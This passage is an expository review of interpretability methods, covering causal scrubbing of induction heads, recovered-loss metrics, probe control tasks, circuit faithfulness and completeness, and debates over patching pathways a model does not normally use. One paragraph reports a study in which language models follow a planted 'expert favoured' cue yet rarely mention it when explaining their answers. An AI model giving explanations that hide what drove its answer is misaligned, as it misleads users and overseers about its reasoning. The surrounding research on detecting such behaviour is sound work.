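The first revision was necessary because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current position and write a transformed copy of the current token into the residual stream. The induction heads seem to have learned to read this copy along with the original. In the textbook test, the copy came from the unrelated text, so a query for "Durs" would also have contained traces of another word. The low figure for queries therefore reflects misleading as well as missing information.

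Allowing three tokens instead of one raised the total to 76%. This suggests that the heads match more than a single token, as head 5.1 does in GPT-2 Small.

Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 were the next problem, because they often attend to earlier copies of the current token. In one text, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" to all the earlier ones. These copies are in different places in every text, so attention weights from an unrelated text are a poor substitute. The researchers let these three heads and the previous-token head run normally, and recovered 91%.

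But letting a head run normally involves no claim about what it does. An account that let every head run normally would recover 100% and explain nothing. So the researchers went back to the simplified previous-token head and replaced the three heads' contribution to the queries with what those heads would write if they always attended to the current token. This recovered 86%. They preferred this account to the 91% one because it was more specific about what the heads do and recovered only five points less.

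The final figure is 89% in the introduction to the researchers' detailed write-up and 86% in their summary. Both are correct, but the higher figure comes from a further revision in an appendix. The previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. For instance, if the tokenizer splits the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, "ve" attends past them to "I". The researchers used a few simple rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and replaced the head's attention only with attention from a position of the same type.

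These tests also give evidence against pointer arithmetic, whose query depends on the location of the earlier copy. Treating heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as though they attended only to the current token still recovered 97% for queries, a test that pointer arithmetic should have failed. The three heads look like the duplicate-token heads that pointer arithmetic would need to find the earlier copy's location. In this model, however, position information enters the queries and keys but not the residual stream, so a first-layer head gets exactly the same vector to pass on from an earlier "Democratic" as from the current one.

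### A stricter version of the test

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, returned to induction in a model with the same design and the same head numbers. Their method, path patching, uses only the second kind of replacement. Researchers list the paths from input to output that matter and feed a different text into all the others. Their measure was

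proportion explained = 1 − (average absolute change in loss under the account ÷ average absolute change when both heads read another text)

Taking the absolute value for each token prevents an improvement on one token from offsetting a loss on another. They also scored every token instead of only those where induction tends to help. The textbook account explained 28.2% by this measure. Adding the first-layer heads' copies of the relevant tokens raised the share explained to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

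Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual tokens on which the account failed. Many were words, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the text. Head 1.5 seemed to raise the probability of certain earlier words just because they had appeared, whether or not the token before them matched, which the researchers call parroting. The account left about 24% of the baseline effect unexplained on text where induction helps, compared with 54% on text where copying any earlier token helps. Letting head 1.5 use the identity of the token it attends to when computing its keys raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

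Head 1.5 therefore matches prefixes and copies, but it also copies without matching prefixes. Neither a prefix-matching score nor a copying score would have revealed the second behaviour.

### How to read recovered loss

The 86% depends on the baseline, which is one reason it can't be read as the share of the circuit that the researchers understand. If the baseline had come from damaging the whole model and had a loss of 1.16 (an invented figure), the textbook account's loss of 0.194 would count as 97% recovered instead of 35%. Redwood Research's bracket study got its baseline by shuffling the correct answers, so its final figure of 72% can't be compared with any of the percentages for induction.

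A false account can also recover everything if its errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes tests on small programs whose workings the researchers already knew. One program adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores this last number, which allows the test to replace it at random:

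| Real last number | Replacement | Error in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| −1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Either | The same | 2 | 50% |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This can happen only because the program makes mistakes that a replacement may accidentally correct. Language models make many such mistakes. After "Newport Folk … Newport", the induction heads in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model favoured "Folk", but the text continued with "Jazz", so weakening induction improved the prediction. If we averaged the plain difference in loss, this improvement could offset damage on other tokens, which is a good reason to prefer their stricter measure.

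The same tests did show that causal scrubbing can detect errors. For a program that adds four numbers in a particular order, the researchers tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two numbers made no difference, as expected, and hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong produced larger losses.

A hypothesis also needs enough detail to separate rival mechanisms. If one of its parts is just "find the token that followed the earlier match", both the induction circuit and pointer arithmetic fit that description, and the test can't distinguish them. The researchers could tell them apart here because they specified the sources of the queries and keys separately.

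The choice of text matters for a similar reason. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If the sequences always repeat at the same distance, the head could pass even a detailed test of its inputs by using a positional shortcut instead of a match.

High recovery also doesn't mean an account is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical parts. With five such parts, an account that includes any three recovers all the loss but misses the other two. Leaving something out can even raise an account's score. If some heads suppress copying, and the test covers only text where copying is correct, an account that ignores those heads scores better than it should.

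The method's creators became less confident about the percentages. Some months later, one of them commented on the original post that they didn't really know what the numbers meant, though a figure like 95% would have suggested that an account was basically correct. In a later comment, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood wrote that the results helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability, because he no longer expected anyone to produce faithful explanations of models beyond toy size. He recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. That is a reasonable standard, but the induction results alone don't justify so much pessimism. They show that the two-head account was too simple for this model and that a few understandable additions repaired most of it.

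### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Causal scrubbing requires an account of how several parts work together. In larger models, researchers more often make a narrower claim, such as that a particular head tells the model which calculation to do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence for claims like this:

| Evidence | Test | What success shows |
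|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the head | The model needs the head for the task |
| Decodability | Train a classifier to read the information from the head's output | The information is present |
| Same-prompt repair | Ablate the head, then restore its own output at certain positions | Where in the text the output matters |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Put the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different calculation | The output carries the calculation, if controls don't have the same effect |

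Quirke tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. The clock questions ask what time it is some number of hours before or after a given time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats on clock questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other type of question.

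The most important of the five was L0H0, the first head in the first layer. Quirke measured repair as

repair = (damage from ablation − damage remaining after restoration) ÷ damage from ablation

Restoring L0H0's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored over the answer. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question. A natural guess is that its output carries information about whether to add or subtract.

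To test this, Quirke took the head's output from a question about adding hours and put it into the model's run on a matching question about subtracting them. The log-probability of the first question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. On its own, this looks like good evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

Quirke then ran a same-computation control, in which both questions require the same operation but differ in other ways. The answer to the question that supplied the activation rose by 1.338 nats. This effect was at least as large as when the operations differed, so there is no evidence that the head's output carries the operation. Wrong answers and answers in impossible formats also rose. L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head can read only the tokens and their positions, so it may be passing on general information about the wording of the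 question.

A same-answer control helps distinguish an activation that carries the calculation from one that carries the answer. It uses two source questions with the same answer, say 9, where one requires addition and the other multiplication. If activations from both questions raise the probability of 9 equally, they may be carrying the answer instead of the calculation.

Quirke's main comparison included eight heads or groups of heads that mattered mainly during the prompt, and none passed the transfer test. For one head in Llama-3-8B, restoring its output over the prompt repaired all the damage, but transferring that output to another question changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. For another, restoring the output repaired 0.95 of the damage, but transferring it changed the log-probability by 0.21 nats in the wrong direction. The full test covered only about 8 of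 the 15 combinations of model and question type, so these results may not hold for the rest.

### Could the transfer test have worked?

Quirke ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, already known to carry a task from one prompt to another. Adding it to the residual stream in Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector had no effect. The head-transfer tests also had to overcome an explicit instruction, so this control doesn't show that those tests could have succeeded.

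For the second control, Quirke trained small transformers to add and subtract modulo 10. One of three training runs produced a compact signal for the operation in the residual stream. Adding this signal to a prompt with the opposite instruction raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the most effective random change of the same size. An explicit instruction can therefore be overcome in principle. But the control used the residual stream of a toy model, whereas the main tests moved the outputs of individual heads in much larger models. The other two runs produced no strong signal of this kind, so they couldn't test sensitivity.

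Quirke also tried transferring an operation through Qwen's residual stream in calculations such as (a + b) × c. A classifier could easily tell addition from subtraction there, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 11% each way, so a large effect from that direction is unlikely. However, one of the two sets of trials showed hardly any change in the output, and no positive control showed that an intervention at that layer could work.

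A head with a real role can also fail the transfer test, because its output may have its effect only in combination with what other heads wrote for the same prompt. Transfer is therefore strong evidence for a role when it succeeds and exceeds its controls, but its failure is fairly weak evidence against one.

The induction circuit is a good candidate for a transfer test, because we know exactly what the previous-token head is supposed to write. Suppose a text contains A B … C D … A. At B the head should write that A came before, and at D that C came before. One could replace its output at D with its output at B. The later head should then attend to D as well as B, and D's logit should rise, if the model uses the induction circuit but not if it uses pointer arithmetic. As a control, one could use the head's output from a position that followed some other token, which disturbs the network by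 a similar amount but shouldn't create a match. A rise in D's logit would be much more informative than a fall in B's, because general damage is unlikely to favour D.

### Control tasks for probes

Decodability needs its own control. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A high score may mean the network represents the property, or that the probe has learned the task itself. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe for parts of speech could just learn that "walk" is a verb.

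Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task that it can learn only by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and gave every occurrence of the word that label, whatever the context. Then they trained the same kind of probe on these labels and calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

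Each word has to keep the same random label wherever it appears. If the label changed with every occurrence, no probe could beat chance on new text, so even a probe that could memorise a lot would look selective.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
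| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large MLP is almost as good at learning random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the MLP made it more selective while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

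Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so the probe can rely more on memorised words there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for being too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best probe just memorises the vocabulary. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialised model, which shouldn't happen if the task measures only the probe's ability to memorise. Low selectivity may therefore mean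 that the probe is too powerful, or that the network makes individual words easy to identify.

Barez and colleagues still recommend selectivity in their 2026 survey, and treat a high value as a sign that the network encodes the property. That is reasonable if the main worry is memorisation, but a high value doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that the head under study is special in encoding it.

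In Quirke's results for Qwen, probes on groups of five selected heads identified the type of question with 77% to 91% accuracy, though the paper gives no figure for L0H0 alone. The information was present, since the match between activations and labels exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled labels in 441 of 468 comparisons across the study. But randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the types of question as well as the selected heads did, or better. Being able to read the type of question from a head is therefore little evidence that the head has a special role.

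Scrambled labels can also serve as a control for interventions. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a wrong answer. This made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the information about the expert's choice still affected the computation that produced the explanation.

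In one model, a direction in the activations predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95. In all three repetitions, intervening on that direction affected the model more than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled labels by the same procedure reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and not from the expert's choice. Without this control, most researchers would probably have accepted the first two results as evidence that the model was using the information. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label test on one measure, but the real and scrambled directions changed its activations by different amounts, even though the directions had the same length.

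## When causal tests accept more than one circuit

Researchers who intervene on a network still summarize the result as a number, such as the share of performance a circuit recovers or the share of answers a patch changes. Different circuits can produce the same number, so these faithfulness and patching scores are also proxy metrics.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small is the usual example. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that 26 attention heads of seven types are mainly responsible for completing a sentence about John and Mary with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference between "Mary", the correct name, and "John", the repeated one.

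Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) for the average when only the heads in circuit C run normally. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps grammatical information but removes the information about which name repeats. Then

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the gap between the model and the circuit was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Other researchers report the ratio F(C) ÷ F(M), or a measure of how far the circuit's output probabilities differ from the model's, so readers need to check the definition before comparing papers.

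If a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and answers correctly when either of them works, then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. To catch such cases, Wang and colleagues also required completeness. For every set K of components in the circuit, this score should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If somebody proposes C₁ and we take K to be all of C₁, nothing remains of the proposed circuit, but the model still answers correctly through C₂. The score is therefore large. A further criterion, minimality, guards against padding. For each component v, there should be some K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

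minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every component in the circuit passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. The completeness test was harder to pass. Scores were small when K was chosen at random, and when whole types of head were removed. But when Wang and colleagues built K one component at a time to make the score as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. There are far too many possible sets to test them all, so a good result on random ones is only weak evidence that the circuit is complete.

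They also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup name movers and the heads that lower the correct name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness than the first circuit. But removing random sets of heads, or whole types of heads, easily showed that it was less complete.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

The circuit is supposed to work by ruling out the repeated name, so it should fail when both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the full model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead.

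Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on similar prompts. Here faithfulness is the ratio F(C) ÷ F(M), so the ideal value is 1:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
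| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain, on prompts that its own description says it can't solve.

Mean ablation causes this. On ordinary prompts only "John" repeats, so the 2022 circuit includes the path from the second "John" into the heads that detect repetition and leaves out the paths from other words. When a researcher isolates the circuit, mean ablation cuts those other paths, including the one from the second "Mary". The circuit can then detect only that "John" repeats, so it suppresses "John" every time and the name movers copy "Mary". Head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends mostly to the second "John" in the isolated circuit.

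So the isolated circuit gets the right answer by a mechanism that the full model doesn't use, and the researcher created that mechanism by choosing which paths to cut. The ratio of 0.895 on the original prompts doesn't show this. The failure is fairly mild, though. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, the circuits they found reused all the original heads. These circuits shared 92% of their connections with the original when "Mary" appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times. Wang and colleagues had found the right heads, but their list of connections was incomplete for these prompts.

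### Listing every explanation of a small network

GPT-2 Small has too many possible circuits to list, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

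They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible subnetwork as though it were the whole network, and calculated

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the network agree ÷ all inputs)

Eighty-five circuits had zero error. A reading of a circuit treats its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and is consistent if every gate's value follows from the gates feeding into it. A search found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

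They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. This uses interchange interventions, which are activation patches that correspond to a change in one variable of the algorithm. The researcher patches activations from a source input s into the run on a base input b, makes the matching swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs:

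interchange intervention accuracy = pairs (b, s) for which the outputs agree ÷ all pairs

Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one.

These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, partly because the search didn't require circuits to be minimal. The 85 should therefore include the whole network, along with circuits that differ only by a useless connection. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that without such a requirement, one can always make another faithful circuit by adding a variable that does nothing. But minimality is hard to establish. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is enough, but proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out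 all of them. Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Another reason is that many of the readings differ only in the threshold above which a value counts as true. Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in which one first-layer neuron has its highest value when both inputs are off and its lowest when both are on. The same behaviour can be read as "not both" if values above −0.003 count as true, or as "neither" if the threshold is 0.321.

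For this second network they also tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity, and four had perfect mappings. Two of these, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same neurons with true and false swapped. The other two just add a redundant step, so the four formulas are much closer to one algorithm than to four. But the location of "A or B" was ambiguous, because either of two neurons could serve as it.

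When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons that a researcher might report as a circuit in a pretrained language model. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

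### Patching through an unused pathway

Language models often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers may patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. They can find this direction with distributed alignment search, which trains for a direction that changes the output as intended when the activations along it are swapped. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the intended change through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

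Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero, but would affect the output if something changed it.

To patch along a direction v of length one, we add ((s − b) · v) v to the base activations b, where s are the source activations. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so that b = (1, 0, 1) and s = (5, 0, 5):

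| Patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Along h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network output 5, but the last one leaves h₃ at 1. It uses the difference in h₁, which the network ignores, to push h₂ to a value it never normally has. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores x in the direction (1, 1, 0).

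Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small's layer-8 MLP, which hardly contributes to indirect object identification. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers at each position but writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model, like h₁ in the example. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference, as a percentage of its original value. The patches were meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, which it does on average when the reduction is above 100%.

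| Location | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that the model doesn't use, and patching the whole MLP didn't help at all. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Most convincingly, Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, though a random MLP hasn't learned anything about names.

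In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers partly ignore, and that this is ordinary in distributed representations.

They show that the check can go wrong by applying it to h₃, which is obviously the right direction in the three-unit network. Changes in h₂ can cancel changes in h₃, so part of the h₃ direction counts as disconnected. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the check makes the right direction look like an illusion.

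That result depends on leaving the remaining vector short. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it spans, which means scaling it to length one, and then the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. Even with rescaling, the check doesn't work in the small network, because the misleading direction leaves a remainder on the same line and so also passes. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. The small network therefore can't show whether the check works in GPT-2, where 768 directions matter.

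Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch in the MLP changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the percentage reduction in logit difference can be misleading. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by half, but the model behaves almost exactly as before.

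GPT-2 usually favours the correct name more strongly, though. Its average logit difference of about 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one direction in one component, particularly as several components normally contribute.

In practice the two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 stores the information. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Patching the whole component is a control that takes little compute and would have given reason for suspicion here. It isn't conclusive, since a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues reasonably doubt that this happens in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads.

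### Many circuits for one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to assume that two circuits that look different must be two mechanisms. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt has five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. They drew the tokens from four bands of training-data frequency and added a mixed control condition. The copying rule is the same in all five conditions.

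Makou and colleagues used an automated method called ACDC. It tests the connections between components one by one, replacing each connection's activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which random tokens replace the five repeated ones. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC drops the connection. They ran it on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three fresh samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

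In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When the researchers instead corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. This drop also makes a positional shortcut unlikely, because the target is always 15 places before the last token and the corruption doesn't change that. A model that copied by position should have kept copying.

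The circuits seemed to be specialised. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them. In that model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones.

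To find out whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They added the connections found only in one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions ÷ gain in the band's own condition

If the extra connections did something specific to their band, the ratio of the accuracy gain on other bands to the gain on their own band should be well below 1. The ratio was 0.81 in the smallest model and between 0.93 and 0.97 in the rest. In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random connections added 1 point.

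The supposedly specific connections were also unstable: only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three samples from their own band. Yet a circuit from one sample worked about equally well on prompts from another. The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as for swaps within a band.

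The best explanation is that the models have several routes for the same information, which makes many connections individually dispensable. Small differences between prompts can then change which ones ACDC keeps. The larger circuits for rare words seem specific to this task, since Makou and colleagues didn't find them when they repeated the study on subject-verb agreement. Transfer was similarly high on that task, from 0.94 to 0.99.

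In the copying task, the band's own connections still had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Makou and colleagues suspect that resampling ablation caused it, because it disappeared when they used zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so there was little left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant. In those three models, however, it was larger than with resampling ablation, reaching about 7 points in the 1-billion-parameter model, so slight specialisation is still possible.

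Identifying the mechanism that interchangeable circuits share takes further evidence. Here, previous-token heads were overrepresented in the shared connections. Heads that attended to the target also showed stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This supports the usual induction circuit over pointer arithmetic, though it is a correlation in the weights rather than the result of an intervention.

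#### How looser evaluation hides the problem

There are two ways to run a circuit defined by its connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. Source-level evaluation, which most earlier studies used, keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection.

For the connections shared by all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect because much of what the researcher meant to remove is still running. It can also hide differences between circuits, since two circuits with different connections from the same components become identical.

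#### A task with two known routes

The transfer test may simply be unable to detect different mechanisms. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines which one applies. Under one rule, the model has to find an earlier copy of the last token and give the token that followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training.

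Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, a separate ablation confirmed that copying needed the later attention heads but not the later MLPs, and that the memorised rule needed the MLPs but not the heads. When the same procedure was applied to these six models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and transfer efficiency was −0.056, so adding one rule's connections didn't help with the other.

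The test can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism. But these two rules are unusually easy to separate, because one depends on attention and the other on MLPs. Training some models to use an induction circuit and others to use pointer arithmetic would be a harder control and more relevant to copying.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions that connect their measurements to their causal claims. They summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric records what changed when somebody intervened. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for that change to single out the proposed mechanism. For activation patching, they list three:

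- The circuit includes all the causal pathways.
- The patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway.
- The metric captures the behaviour that the researcher wants to explain.

The first fails in the example with two parallel circuits, and the second fails in Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network. Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to say so in the abstract and name its strategy for identifying the cause. They also want it to list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if they were false. They take the idea from econometrics, where researchers still disagree about causes but are expected to state their assumptions.

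They support this with an audit of ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, and five treated a validation metric as causal support without making the distinction. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because its coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title, where a section on assumptions could hardly appear.

The first audit also seems unfair to Wang and colleagues. It marks their paper as having no test that could have counted against its claims, but their search for incomplete sets directly tested the first assumption, and they reported that the circuit failed. Lin and Liu rightly say that their position doesn't depend on the counts. Their demand is sensible even if the field is doing better than they suggest, but a list of assumptions could easily become a formality if nobody tests them.

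The other response is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people to predict or control a model's behaviour. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. They also interpret part of Wu and colleagues' reply as taking this view, since a direction found by alignment search can help steer a model even if the model normally uses another one.

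Someone who only wants to change a model's output may reasonably not care which pathway the change goes through. But successfully changing an output is poor evidence of where the model stores something. Earlier researchers had found that a method for editing facts in language models works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway.

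Prediction is a more demanding standard if it covers new inputs and interventions. The 2022 circuit predicted GPT-2's behaviour well, but not when "Mary" appeared twice. The two formulations of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, but most rival explanations in this field do not. For example, the induction circuit and pointer arithmetic predict different results when a researcher moves a previous-token head's output from one position to another. When two explanations differ like this, a researcher can run the experiment instead of deciding whether uniqueness matters.
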